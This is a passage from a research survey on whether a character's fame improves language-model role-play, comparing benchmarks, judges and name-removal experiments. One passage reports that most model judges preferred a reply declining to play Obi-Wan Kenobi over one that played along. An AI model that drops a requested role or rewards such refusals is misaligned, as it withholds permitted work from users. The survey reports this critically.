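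Unlike a win rate, FURINA's score reflects how much better the winning reply was. FURINA compares each model's reply with one from GPT-4.1 and awards 3 points for a strong win, 1 for a narrow win, 0.5 for a tie and none for a loss. The score is the percentage of the maximum points, so a model that tied every time would get about 17%.

Suppose a model gives ten replies as a known character and ten as an invented one, and the judge reaches the same verdict in both orders:

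| Character | Strong wins | Narrow wins | Losses | Win rate | FURINA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 4 | 0 | 6 | 40% | 12/30 = 40% |
| Invented | 0 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6/30 = 20% |

The model's win rate is 20 percentage points higher when it plays the invented character, but FURINA's score favors the known character by the same margin. Both results are correct because the model was usually slightly better than GPT-4.1 as the invented character and occasionally excellent as the known one.

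FURINA compares the tested model's replies with GPT-4.1's, which makes the effect of prominence harder to measure. GPT-4.1 was also trained on text about the known characters, so its replies should also improve when it plays them. The gap in FURINA's scores between known and unknown characters therefore measures how much more the tested model gained than GPT-4.1 did. If knowing the character helped both models equally, there might be no gap. Peng and Chen's comparison avoids this problem because both replies come from the same model.

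### Predicting recorded choices

If there is a record of what the figure did, researchers can score a prediction without a judge. Wang and colleagues tested CoSER partly on LifeChoice, in which models predict the decisions of characters in novels. GPT-4o got 76% right, and CoSER's larger model, fine-tuned on scenes from famous novels, got 93%. Some of those correct answers may come from memory of the plots. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes TwinVoice as a test in which a model is given someone's history and four possible responses to a new situation, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

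Invented characters have made no real choices to compare a model's answers with, so El Boudouri and colleagues asked volunteers what each character would do. They kept a yes-or-no question only if more than 70% agreed on the answer. After all their filters, 9,018 of 18,850 scenarios remained. This gives a clear answer key, but it tests whether a model does what most people would expect of the character, and a real MEP sometimes does something unexpected.

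Occhipinti and colleagues asked a judge which of three biographies belonged to the speaker in a dialogue. Models without fine-tuning often copied details from the biography into their lines. This made the speaker easy to identify, so a correct answer was weak evidence that the model had played them well.

### Whether the judge knows the figure

Chen and colleagues raised the problem that judges know too little about unfamiliar characters. This is especially serious for studies of prominence, because how much a judge knows about a figure also depends on the figure's prominence.

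A judge that lacks information about the less prominent figure can miss a real gap in accuracy. Suppose a model answers five questions as a head of state and five as an MEP, and gets four right for the head of state but only one for the MEP. If the judge catches the one error about the head of state but accepts any plausible answer about the MEP, it scores the head of state at 80% and the MEP at 100%, although the MEP's true score is 20%.

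A gap can also arise because the judge has less information about the MEP. It may recognise and reward the head of state's favourite phrases but fail to recognise an equally good copy of the MEP's way of speaking. *TRACE Bench* (2026) notes that fixed scoring guides often require a score for qualities the dialogue gives no evidence about. A judge asked to rate the MEP's sense of humour from a letter about late trains can only guess, whereas for the head of state it might draw on its training data.

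A character profile helps the judge only if the judge can use it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, tested the more basic skill of recognising who is speaking. Models saw a line from a named character and a reply, then chose who gave the reply from four or five candidates with detailed profiles. The dialogues came from novels, screenplays and videos of experts explaining their subject to people of different ages. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4o, the judge in both PersonaGym and CoSER.

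In one case, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply is that Harry is getting obsessed with Malfoy. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 75% chance that Hermione was replying and a 10% chance that Ron was, because the tone seemed too measured for Ron. It gave more weight to style than to who was talking to whom.

These figures are lower than judges would score on ordinary dialogue. Zhou and colleagues kept 28,565 of over 110,000 exchanges, dropping short replies and any exchange where another model, Qwen-max, was more than 50% confident of the right answer. They gave twenty human volunteers only 50 items each, taken from cases where the model DeepSeek-R1 had been confidently wrong, and the volunteers averaged 90.8%. Those items are not necessarily hard for people, so the difference between 68.8% and 90.8% does not precisely measure how far models lag behind them.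 Some items were also odd, such as one that listed both "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as candidates.

The models in PersonaEval date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But researchers often keep using older models as judges. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) used GPT-4o, and *From Facts to Personas* (2026) had the smaller GPT-4o-mini rate characters' biographical knowledge from 0 to 10.

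PersonaEval shows that a judge with the right information may still misjudge a character. Because it supplied the profiles, it doesn't show how much information judges have about obscure figures. A judge may also base its choice on something other than fidelity. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), a user greets a model as if it were Obi-Wan Kenobi. Twelve of 21 model judges preferred a reply denying that it was Obi-Wan to one that played along. Six of seven people preferred the role-play, and the seventh chose neither. This was a single greeting with no explicit instruction to play a part, but a judge with this preference would reward a model for dropping the role, which the model may do more often with figures it has little information about.

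One remedy is to tell the judge to ignore its prior knowledge of the figure. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) instructed its judge to use only the supplied profile, and neither to reward nor to penalise traits the profile left out. This treats famous and obscure figures more equally, if the judge can set its knowledge aside. But a model then gets no credit for correctly recalling something about a famous figure that the profile omits, so the scores leave out part of the advantage of prominence.

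A better way to measure the effect of prominence would be to give the judge extensive material about both figures that the imitating model doesn't see. CoSER does this for fictional scenes by showing the judge the original dialogue. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with human preferences between models 68.6% of the time with the dialogue and 64.3% without it. DeepSeek-R1 agreed 77.5% of the time with it and 77.2% without it. These gains were small, but the scenes came from renowned books, which may have been in the judges' training data. The original dialogue would probably help more with a character who wasn't in that data.

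## Factual accuracy when the model speaks as the character

A model can get a character's facts wrong in two ways. If its training data contains too little about an MEP, it may invent a school that the MEP attended. If the data contains a lot about a head of state, and the user sets the conversation on the eve of an election, the model may mention the actual result, which the head of state could not have known that evening. More training text about a figure should make inventions rarer, but it also gives the model more to reveal too early.

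### From leading to minor characters

To study both errors, Sadeq and colleagues needed characters of varying popularity and a full record of what each one had lived through. They had GPT-3.5 split the scripts of their 1,152 storylines (the eight *Harry Potter* films count as one) into 2.4 million events, 1.1 million of them lines of speech, and gave each event a time stamp. The dataset has 72,000 questions for about 2,000 characters, divided equally among four tasks:

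- **Adversarial interviews** ask about something from another story. Anakin Skywalker from *Star Wars*, for example, has to explain how his friendship with Spock from *Star Trek* influenced him.
- **Open-ended interviews** ask about the character's own story, such as Hagrid's fondest memory of Harry, Ron and Hermione.
- **Dialogue completion** supplies lines from a scene and asks for the character's reply.
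- **Scene-grounded interviews** ask the character about a scene as it happens.

In dialogue completion and scene-grounded interviews, the character should know only what has happened so far.

Sadeq and colleagues found that factual precision fell from leading to minor characters, but they ranked only characters from the *How to Train Your Dragon* films, so this is weak evidence for how steep the fall is in general. In one of their sample replies, the baseline system played Gorbag, a minor orc in *The Lord of the Rings*. Asked why he had betrayed Sauron to join the Avengers, Gorbag called the Avengers a means to his own power. Tony Stark, asked how he built a Kryptonite suit to fight Superman, at least objected that Kryptonite belongs to a different universe, though he then described building the suit. But fame didn't always help, since Anakin accepted the premise that he and Spock were friends.

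### Checking each claim before the character speaks

Sadeq and colleagues' remedy, RoleFact, lets the model use what it remembers only when it is fairly sure of it. It works in five steps:

1. The model drafts a reply using the character's profile and scenes retrieved from the script.
2. It splits the draft into separate factual claims.
3. It compares each claim with the retrieved scenes and keeps those the scenes support.
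4. For each remaining claim, the system asks the model $m$ times whether the story supports it. If the model says yes $k$ times, the claim stays when $k/m \geq t$. Sadeq and colleagues set the threshold $t$ at 0.6.
5. The model rewrites the draft without the rejected claims, and can correct a false assumption in the question.

When asked about Hagrid's fondest memory, the baseline had him reminisce about flying on the back of Norbert, his pet dragon, which never happens in the story. If a RoleFact draft included the claim "Hagrid flew on Norbert's back" and the retrieved scenes didn't mention a flight, the system might ask the model ten times whether this happened. If two of the ten answers were yes, $k/m$ would be 0.2 and RoleFact would remove the claim. RoleFact's actual reply recalled a visit to Buckbeak, another of Hagrid's animals, before his trial.

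With GPT-3.5, RoleFact raised factual precision on all four tasks:

| Task | Baseline | RoleFact |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interviews | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Open-ended interviews | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Dialogue completion | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Scene-grounded interviews | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Sadeq and colleagues tested a stricter system on the adversarial questions, one that skipped the poll and deleted everything the retrieved scenes didn't support. Its precision was only 0.65, and its average reply contained 2.8 supported facts, compared with 3.7 for RoleFact. Human raters gave its speaking style 4.3 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for RoleFact. Consulting the model's memory was therefore useful.

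The poll may help little with a minor character, though. If a model knew nothing about the character and answered yes or no at random, it would say yes at least six times out of ten in 38% of polls, so it would keep 38% of claims whether they were true or false. RoleFact would then depend almost entirely on the retrieved scenes.

Even so, Sadeq and colleagues report a larger relative gain for less popular characters. Precision rose by 22.9% when they left out the ten most popular characters in each story, compared with 18.0% for all characters on the adversarial questions. The lower starting precision of minor characters could explain the whole difference, so RoleFact may not help them more. The 18.0% gain was a rise of 0.11, from 0.61 to 0.72, and the same rise from 0.48 would be a gain of 22.9%.

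### How much came from the name

Sadeq and colleagues also removed one source of information at a time, using GPT-3.5 and the adversarial questions:

| Version of RoleFact | Factual precision | Supported facts per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.72 | 3.7 |
| Without the profile | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| Without retrieved scenes | 0.58 | 3.2 |
| Without the name | 0.56 | 3.3 |

Removing the character's name reduced precision the most. Without the name, RoleFact did worse than the baseline, which had the name but none of RoleFact's checks. Sadeq and colleagues conclude that the largest share of the facts came from the model's training.

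The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the adversarial questions make the name especially useful. To deny a friendship with Spock, the model needs the information that its character is from *Star Wars*, which the name provides. The polling prompt also contains the character's name and the title of the story, so hiding them probably weakened the checks as well as the draft. Removing the profile also reduced the number of supported facts, the other measure in the table, more than removing the name did.

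The study's three models (GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B) are now old. Today's largest models will recall facts about a wider range of minor characters, but Li found that newer models recall obscure facts no better than older ones of the same size, which suggests that the gap has not closed. Later tests of characters' factual knowledge have mostly used well-known figures, so they provide more evidence about the opposite error than about how steeply accuracy now falls as characters become less popular.

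### Prominent in which language

A character can be famous in one language and little known in another, like the Chinese television commander Li Yunlong. *RoleEval* (Shen, Li and Xiong, 2023) contains 20 multiple-choice questions, in both Chinese and English, about each of 300 people and fictional characters. Of these, 200 are known internationally and 100 mainly in China. Three of the 20 questions require combining facts, such as identifying Hailey Bieber's husband and then the part he played in *Men in Black 3*. The test measures knowledge about a character without asking the model to play them, and guessing would score 25%.

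| Model | International characters, in Chinese | International characters, in English | Chinese characters, in Chinese | Chinese characters, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.4% | 76.0% | 62.8% | 60.3% |
| Qwen-72B | 67.5% | 65.3% | 66.2% | 50.3% |
| Yi-34B | 65.8% | 65.4% | 64.6% | 53.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 36.3% | 43.2% |

Qwen-72B, which comes from a Chinese developer, was 15.9 percentage points less accurate in English than in Chinese on characters known mainly in China. The difference was only 2.2 points on international characters, so translation alone can't account for the loss. Qwen had apparently learned about the Chinese characters from Chinese text and could use only part of that knowledge in English.

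GPT-4's lower scores on the Chinese characters are harder to interpret. While writing the questions, Shen and colleagues aimed to keep GPT-4's accuracy on each character between 30% and 90%, and at least 15 points above GPT-3.5's. This will have narrowed the gap between its averages for the two groups. The models also date from 2023, and newer ones may be better at transferring knowledge between languages.

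The same could happen with politicians. If nearly everything written about a Finnish MEP is in Finnish, a model may recall more about them when the user asks in Finnish.

### Characters who know their own future

In one of Sadeq and colleagues' scene-grounded interviews, Harry Potter has just joined his house at Hogwarts when Snape gives him a strange look. When asked what the look means, the baseline model, speaking as Harry, talks about the prophecy and Snape's final actions, which come years later. The model could make this mistake only because it had learned what happens later in the story.

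*TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests for such errors by placing 14 main characters at particular moments in *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. The researchers chose these series partly because models have good knowledge of them. They wrote 10,895 questions and ran their main experiments on 600. The researchers told the model playing each character not to mention anything from the character's future. A GPT-4 model then judged each answer, using a note on what the character should know at that point.

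| What the question concerns | Example | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A later event | Asking first-year Harry who his wife is | 46.0% |
| A past event the character missed | Asking Hermione whether she saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak | 74.0% |
| A past event the character attended | Asking Ron the same question | 90.0% |
| Other facts about the past, half of them with a false premise | Asking Harry how he joined Slytherin, when he is in Gryffindor | 65.5% |

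GPT-4o recalled what the characters had been through but often revealed later events. Comparing models suggests that knowledge of the story makes this error possible but doesn't determine how often it happens. Mistral 7B correctly answered 63% of questions about events the character had attended and 44.5% of those about later events. GPT-3.5 scored much higher on attended events, at 91%, but only 29% on later ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same as GPT-3.5 on attended events and higher on later ones, at 46.5%.

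These results don't show that minor characters would reveal less, because all 14 characters are famous. Half of the questions about later events also describe the event. One asks first-year Harry how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to Hogwarts, which happens the following year. A model with no training data about Harry could fail this question by answering as if the event had already happened.

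Supplying more text can make the problem worse. When Ahn and colleagues retrieved passages from the books without regard to time, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on later events fell from 46.5% to 33.5%, although it rose from 59% to 72% on other facts about the past. They got much better results by having the model first identify when the event took place and whether the character was there, then adding a reminder to the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on later events to 94.5%, although its accuracy on events the character attended fell from 90% to 83%.

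The judge's score for personality also fell slightly, from 6.26 to 6.02 out of 7. Ahn and colleagues think the judge favoured characters who answered freely, whether or not they should have known the answer. If so, scoring only personality could reward characters for knowing things they shouldn't.

### Facts from outside the character's world

In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on what 20 historical characters from five cultural regions should not know. They asked whether William Shakespeare knew Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate run, they asked him who had taught her to play chess, with five options including "I cannot answer that question". They also asked about modern things such as smartphones.

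GPT-4o often denied knowing about something and then answered the question about it anyway. It did this in 65.0% of cases involving modern things, such as smartphones when it played Shakespeare, and 78.0% of cases involving particular people or characters, such as the name of Beth Harmon's chess teacher. For GPT-5.5, the first figure fell to 4.5%, but the second rose to 87.8%. When Han and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play the person in question, such as Beth Harmon, it gave the same correct answer 98.3% of the time, so its earlier answers were rarely guesses.

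The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the problem, because it looks like an exam and the prompt asked the model both to select the correct answer and to choose what the character would say. When GPT-4o first had to say, in the same conversation, whether its character knew the person, it declined 80.6% of the factual questions about people and characters, up from 10.4%.

Han and colleagues also compared characters from different regions. Averaged over six models, the rate of denying knowledge and then answering was higher for English-speaking (48.6%) and Spanish (56.0%) characters than for Indonesian (37.9%) and Korean (36.5%) ones. They suggest that knowledge a model has learned well is harder to suppress. However, each historical character was asked about modern figures from the same region, so the difference may come from how much the models learned about those figures. The pattern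 did not hold for GPT-5.5, whose rate was lowest for English-speaking characters (38.9%), compared with 50.4% for Korean ones.

### When obscurity makes a character know too much

A model can stay within a character's knowledge only if it knows where that knowledge ends, which may be harder with obscure people. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993 and asked them about American presidents, including some who took office after the person's death. Llama-3.1-8B declined 18.7% of the questions about the years after death, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, and two other models less than 3%. In one reply, a model playing Marie Curie said she didn't know who the 46th president was, then had her husband tell her it was Joe Biden.

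The prompt told the models to output only the answer, which discouraged them from declining. It also gave only the person's name, so the models had to recall when that person died. Llama gave the right year of death 84% of the time when playing the person and about 91% of the time when it wasn't. It would presumably recall the year less often for less famous people while knowing just as much about American presidents, so in this test a more obscure character would be more likely to show knowledge of events after their death.

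A character can also reveal information that appears only in the prompt and that the character shouldn't know. Zhang tested this with hidden speech, actions and messages, and even when the characters were invented, models with downloadable weights used the hidden information 61 percentage points more often than they would by guessing. Abundant training text is therefore only one cause of excess knowledge. Because the facts about an invented character come from the prompt, Wu and colleagues count contradictions of the supplied context as hallucinations for invented characters, and misremembered training knowledge as hallucinations for established ones.

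### Measuring both errors together

Testing only whether a model reveals too much, or only whether it withholds what it should know, can make a bad imitation look good. A model can avoid the first error by refusing every question and the second by answering every question.

In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of error on the same nine famous figures as Shao and colleagues. They planted one error in each of 990 questions. Half of the questions contained a false detail the character should correct, such as telling Isaac Newton that the wrong person invented the microscope. The other half mentioned something the character could not have known about, such as Marie Curie's work.

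GPT-4o detected 44% of the false details and 52% of the references to things beyond the character's knowledge. None of the 21 models detected more than 65% of either kind. The false details were small changes to true statements, which makes them easy to miss even when a model has learned a lot about the figure. GPT-4o was much better at detecting an impossible relationship (69%) than an impossible opinion or feeling (24%).

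Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, wrote 4,386 multiple-choice questions about characters in eight novels, including *A Study in Scarlet* and *Treasure Island*. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them and should decline the other 1,944. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini different material to work from:

| Material supplied | Correct answers to what the character could know | Correct refusals of what the character could not know |
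|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% |
| Passages from the whole novel | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| The character's own scenes and the facts available to them | 68.1% | 81.2% |

With only a profile, GPT-5-mini did poorly on both. Random guessing among the five options would have scored 20%, so the model recalled few of the details the questions covered, even in well-known novels. Adding passages from the whole novel supplied those details but also gave each character access to what everyone else knew.

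Restricting the material to what the character could know improved both scores, but the refusal score overstates the system's performance. Tang and colleagues labelled which characters could know each fact, and these labels determined both what the system could look up and which questions it should decline. When they shuffled the labels inside the system, correct answers fell to 30.5%, while refusals stayed high at 77.2%. One can usually work out such labels for a novel, because it shows who was present in each scene. For a head of state or an MEP, the public record often doesn't show who attended a meeting or read a memo.

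## What a known name adds when the prompt already describes the character

Suppose a user gives a model equally detailed profiles of the MEP and the head of state. The model no longer has to recall the MEP's school or party, but it may still impersonate the head of state better, because that name also cues speeches, interviews and other people's impressions that don't fit in a profile. Three groups of researchers have tested for this remaining advantage, all with fictional characters, and their results range from almost no advantage to a large one.

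### Taking the name out of the prompt

Peng and Chen ran their name-removal experiment on two tests, including CharacterEval. The figures below are averages of CharacterEval's five measures of how well the replies fit the character, each scored from 1 to 5.

| Model | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |

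Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant, and at 0.092 points it covers about 2% of the scale. There is probably a real effect behind it, though. CharacterEval gives each model 12 separate scores, including ones for fluency and empathy, and removing the name lowered 31 of the 36 scores across the three models. (These aren't 36 independent tests, because many of the scores concern the same replies.)

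Replacing the name with a placeholder lowered GPT-4o's score for the character's behaviour by 0.23, but lowered its three knowledge scores by only about 0.05 each. This is odd if a name helps mainly by bringing back facts, because the knowledge scores should then have fallen most. The name may have cued how the character acts, or the placeholder may just have made GPT-4o write plainer replies. When Peng and Chen added a four-letter personality type to the anonymous prompt, GPT-4o's behaviour score rose by about 0.8. Four letters contain very little information about any particular character, so this score may respond to almost any encouragement to be expressive.

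Llama 3.1 405B's overall score may not have fallen without the name because the model knew little about the characters to begin with. Even with the name, it scored lowest of the three models on showing knowledge of the character, and Shen and colleagues had found that an earlier Llama model knew far less about Chinese characters than Chinese models did. This is a guess, since nobody checked what Llama 3.1 knew about these 77 characters.

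The names of friends and rivals stayed in the prompt and could reveal who the anonymous character was, a problem Peng and Chen acknowledge. In one example, Professor McGonagall asks Draco Malfoy about his first flying lesson and mentions Potter, Gryffindor and Quidditch. The model playing the anonymous character sneered at Longbottom and called Potter a "mudblood-loving Gryffindor". A model that has learned the *Harry Potter* books could write that with little help from the name Malfoy.

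On their other test, RoleAgentBench, replies written with the name won more often than replies written without it. This is probably partly because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw the character's name and was told to favour the reply with more knowledge and memories of the role, "the richer, the better". A model that recalled extra details from training could therefore win even when the question didn't call for them.

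### Known and invented characters in FURINA

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on FURINA's ten known and ten invented characters, counting a model with its reasoning mode on as a separate one. All 12 scored higher on the known characters, in both English and Chinese. The English gap ranged from 0.04 percentage points for Qwen3-8B to 19.02 for DeepSeek-R1, and the Chinese gap from 2.93 to 17.24.

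The gap was usually larger when a model reasoned, meaning that it wrote out its thinking before replying. Four models ran both ways:

| Model | English, no reasoning | English, reasoning | Chinese, no reasoning | Chinese, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 15.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.36 | 11.92 | 8.70 | 17.24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.47 | 12.43 | 8.24 | 15.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.58 | 11.42 | 10.31 | 9.65 |

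Reasoning widened the gap in all of these eight comparisons except Claude in Chinese. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, also had a larger gap than V3 in English (19.02 against 5.92), but it had a smaller one in Chinese (8.31 against 15.90).

Reasoning mostly improved scores for both invented and known characters, but it helped more with the known ones. In English, for example, Qwen3-32B improved from 12.4 to 21.1 on invented characters and from 16.8 to 32.8 on known ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads models to rely on what they already know about a character and makes them worse at following instructions, which would hurt invented characters most. But there is little sign of this in the scores, since reasoning lowered the score for invented characters in only two of the eight comparisons.

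FURINA also measures hallucination, which it defines differently for known and invented characters. Giving Harry Potter the wrong godfather would count as misremembering training knowledge, while a jealous outburst from Zero, an invented fugitive who cannot feel emotions, would count as contradicting the prompt. Wu and colleagues looked for the first error in replies that tested factual recall and the second in replies that tested use of the context. Another model then searched the judge's written reasoning for signs that the judge had noticed a hallucination.

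Among the Qwen3 models in Chinese, reasoning raised both hallucination rates, even though it also raised the models' overall scores. Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. Comparing the two rates can't show whether models are more accurate with known characters, because the rates count different errors on different questions. If a model playing Harry Potter contradicted his profile, for example, the rate for known characters generally wouldn't count that error.

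There are only five characters of each type in each language, so the results depend a lot on which ones were chosen. The known English characters are Harry Potter, King Lear, Telemachus, the Little Prince and Miles Ryan, a small-town sheriff from a Nicholas Sparks novel. The invented ones are all from science fiction or a similar genre. Besides Zero, they include Memnos, a seven-foot crystalline being that communicates in thought-images, and Lyra Vex, who audits other people's emotions while repressing her own.

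These choices may have biased the scores against the invented characters. One of FURINA's five measures rewards replies that sound natural and empathetic and penalises robotic ones. On this measure, DeepSeek-R1 scored 33.6 points lower in English with invented characters than with known ones. But Zero should sound a little robotic, so some of that gap may be a penalty for playing him accurately.

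Wu and colleagues also placed their characters in scenes from existing books. In one, Miles Ryan is aboard the whaling ship from *Moby-Dick* and compares Captain Ahab's pursuit of the whale to his own search for the driver who killed his wife. Ryan, a widowed sheriff, fits into that conversation more easily than a crystalline being would. The English books include all seven *Harry Potter* novels, *The Little Prince* and the *Odyssey*, so some known characters may have appeared in scenes from their own stories.

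### A larger comparison with matched profiles

In *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 109 known characters with 102 invented ones. The known characters came from popular films, series, animations and games, including *Breaking Bad* and *Naruto*. To make the profiles comparable, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write all of them using the same template, with fields such as traits, relationships and goals. Claude summarised fan wiki pages for the known characters and stories written by another model for the invented ones.

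The researchers later revised the paper as *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, which reports these scores:

| Model | PersonaGym, known | PersonaGym, invented | CoSER, known | CoSER, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.50 | 4.43 | 20.7 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.66 | 4.61 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| Mistral Small | 4.58 | 4.53 | 30.6 | 34.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 4.68 | 4.68 | 22.8 | 24.8 |
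| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.53 | 4.54 | 39.1 | 41.6 |

On PersonaGym, models scored at most 0.07 points out of 5 higher with known characters than with invented ones, though that test could easily miss a modest advantage. On CoSER, where models' scores differ more, all five models scored higher with the invented characters, by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

Known characters did not consistently score higher than invented ones for speaking style in PersonaGym, although fame might be expected to help most there because a model may have read thousands of a famous character's lines. Known characters scored 0.12 higher with Qwen3-8B and 0.13 lower with OLMo. PersonaGym's judge works from a description, so these scores don't show whether the models captured how famous characters really talk.

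Human raters found little difference either. Three people scored the replies of two models for about a fifth of the characters, and the average scores for known and invented characters differed by at most 0.11 on a five-point scale. Only one person rated each reply, so these averages are rough.

The first version of the paper found larger gaps on PersonaGym, from 0.05 to 0.18 points, all statistically significant. It tested two GPT-oss models instead of Mistral Small and OLMo, but this can't explain why the later gaps are smaller, because the gap shrank for the three models in both versions. For Qwen3-235B, the gap fell from 0.18 to 0.05.

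The revision also used a shorter profile template, and the scoring or the scenes probably changed too, since Qwen3-8B's CoSER score for known characters dropped from 37 to 21. In the first version, the profiles of known characters averaged 772 words and those of invented characters 653, which may have helped the known characters for reasons unrelated to fame. Their advantage mostly disappeared when the same researchers redid the experiment, so whatever the cause, it is weak evidence that fame matters.

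As a further check, Jun and colleagues paired each known character with the invented character whose profile was most similar, then swapped their names and other basic details, such as age and appearance. One hybrid might have Harry Potter's name but an invented student's temperament and goals, and the other would have the reverse. If models relied heavily on their memory of Harry Potter, they should do worse with the hybrid that has his name, because that memory would clash with the profile.

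The swap made little difference to the models' scores. On PersonaGym, it lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 0.17 points on one set of hybrids and 0.18 on the other, and DeepSeek V3.2's by 0.16 and 0.11. CoSER scores changed by about a point at most. Jun and colleagues attribute the small losses to conflicts between the swapped details and the rest of the profile. The results suggest that a famous name doesn't override a profile that contradicts it. They don't show whether a famous name helps when the profile agrees with it, which is the usual situation.

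The researchers also limit their conclusion to rich profiles. The profiles they used covered a character's moral standards, likes and dislikes, usual emotions, and behaviour among friends and in arguments, which leaves little for the model to add from memory.

### Villains as a rival explanation

According to Jun and colleagues, a character's morality matters far more than their fame. On CoSER, models scored 5.89 to 9.22 points lower playing immoral characters than playing moral ones. The 9.22 figure, for DeepSeek V3.2, is uncertain because the paper's more detailed scores for that model imply a gap of about 5.2. For every model, though, the gap between moral and immoral characters was larger than the gap between known and invented ones. Human raters also scored immoral characters 0.24 to 0.50 points lower on CoSER, even though they were told not to reward or penalise a reply for its morality.

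PersonaGym also shows a gap between moral and immoral characters, of 0.20 to 0.36 points, but this is weak evidence about fidelity. One of the test's five scores rewards the absence of toxic language, so a model loses points for making the Joker sound as nasty as he should. Immoral characters scored 1.2 to 1.9 points lower than moral ones on that score, while the two groups never differed by more than 0.14 points on the other four.

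To find out whether immorality itself caused the gap, Jun and colleagues had a model rewrite the profiles of moral characters to make them immoral, and the reverse, while keeping the length and style the same. They tested the new profiles on Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3.2:

- Making moral characters immoral lowered CoSER scores by 22.2 and 19.9 points.
- Making immoral characters moral raised them by 3.5 and 1.8 points.
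- Changing only a moral character's goal to an immoral one lowered them by 12.1 and 14.7 points.

The drops are much larger than the original gap between moral and immoral characters. Contradictions in the new profiles, such as a kind and loyal person who now wants to enslave a city, may explain some of the drops. But turning villains into good people must also create contradictions, and those characters' scores went up.

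Part of the cause seems to be the training that makes models agreeable. Jun and colleagues tested OLMo after successive training stages. The moral gap on CoSER was 4.5 points after the model was trained to follow instructions, and 7.6 after the next stage, which trained it to favour preferred replies over rejected ones. Over that stage, its fidelity score for immoral characters fell from 13.4 to 7.0, while its score for moral characters rose slightly.

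This matters for studies of fame because one group of characters may contain more villains than the other. Let $p_I$ be the share of invented characters who are immoral, $p_K$ the share of known characters who are, and $m$ the number of points that immorality costs. Known characters will then come out ahead by

$$(p_I - p_K)\,m$$

even if fame has no effect at all. In the first version of Jun and colleagues' paper, 56% of the invented characters and 44% of the known ones counted as negative. If those shares also held in the revision, a penalty of 0.3 points on PersonaGym would put known characters ahead by about 0.04. That is most of the small advantage they had. On CoSER, the same imbalance would favour known characters by a little under a point, so correcting for it would increase the invented characters' lead.

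Villains probably don't explain FURINA's results. Of its ten English characters, only Lyra Vex, who hunts down dissidents for an authoritarian regime, is clearly a villain. OpenAI's o3 scored 12.55 points higher with the known characters than with the other five, which include Vex. For her immorality alone to produce that gap, it would have to lower o3's score with her by more than 60 points.

### Why the experiments disagree

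The number of characters is one clear difference. If scores vary between characters with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference between $n_K$ known and $n_I$ invented characters is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_K}+\frac{1}{n_I}}$$

This is $0.63\sigma$ with five characters in each group, as in each language of FURINA, and $0.14\sigma$ with groups of 109 and 102. Differences that arise only from the choice of characters will therefore tend to be more than four times as large in FURINA. The agreement between FURINA's 12 models does little to rule out such a difference, since they all played the same characters.

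The Chinese characters are a separate sample and also show an advantage for known characters, so bad luck in choosing the English ones is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But Wu and colleagues used the same method to invent characters in both languages, and the Chinese ones are similarly strange. They include a spirit made of flowing text and a leader with a translucent, nebula-like body. A bias against such characters would affect the results in both languages. Testing the same models on a few dozen ordinary invented people would show how much of the gap remains.

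The studies also differ in how much detail their profiles give the model. FURINA's profile of Miles Ryan is about 400 words long, compared with roughly 700 for the average profile in the first version of Jun and colleagues' study. A shorter profile plausibly leaves more gaps that only a model that knows the character could fill from memory, but none of the three experiments tested this by shortening the same characters' profiles step by step. Jun and colleagues rewrote their profiles as continuous prose, which made little difference, but the prose versions kept all the information.

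A name may also help more when the task goes beyond the profile. PersonaGym's questions are suited to the assigned persona, so the profile will often contain what the model needs. This may be why removing the name hurt performance far more on Sadeq and colleagues' questions about other stories than in Peng and Chen's experiment, although the two studies also differ in their models, characters and scoring. FURINA only partly fits this explanation. It tests knowledge that the prompt leaves out, but DeepSeek-R1's 33.6-point gap was in how natural it sounded.

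The judges could raise or lower the scores of known characters. A judge may reward details it recognises, but CoSER's judge looks for flaws and may find more of them in a known character. That could explain why invented characters scored higher there. The human ratings on CoSER partly support this, because raters slightly preferred the known characters with one model and the invented ones with the other. Hiding the characters' names from the judge would test it directly.

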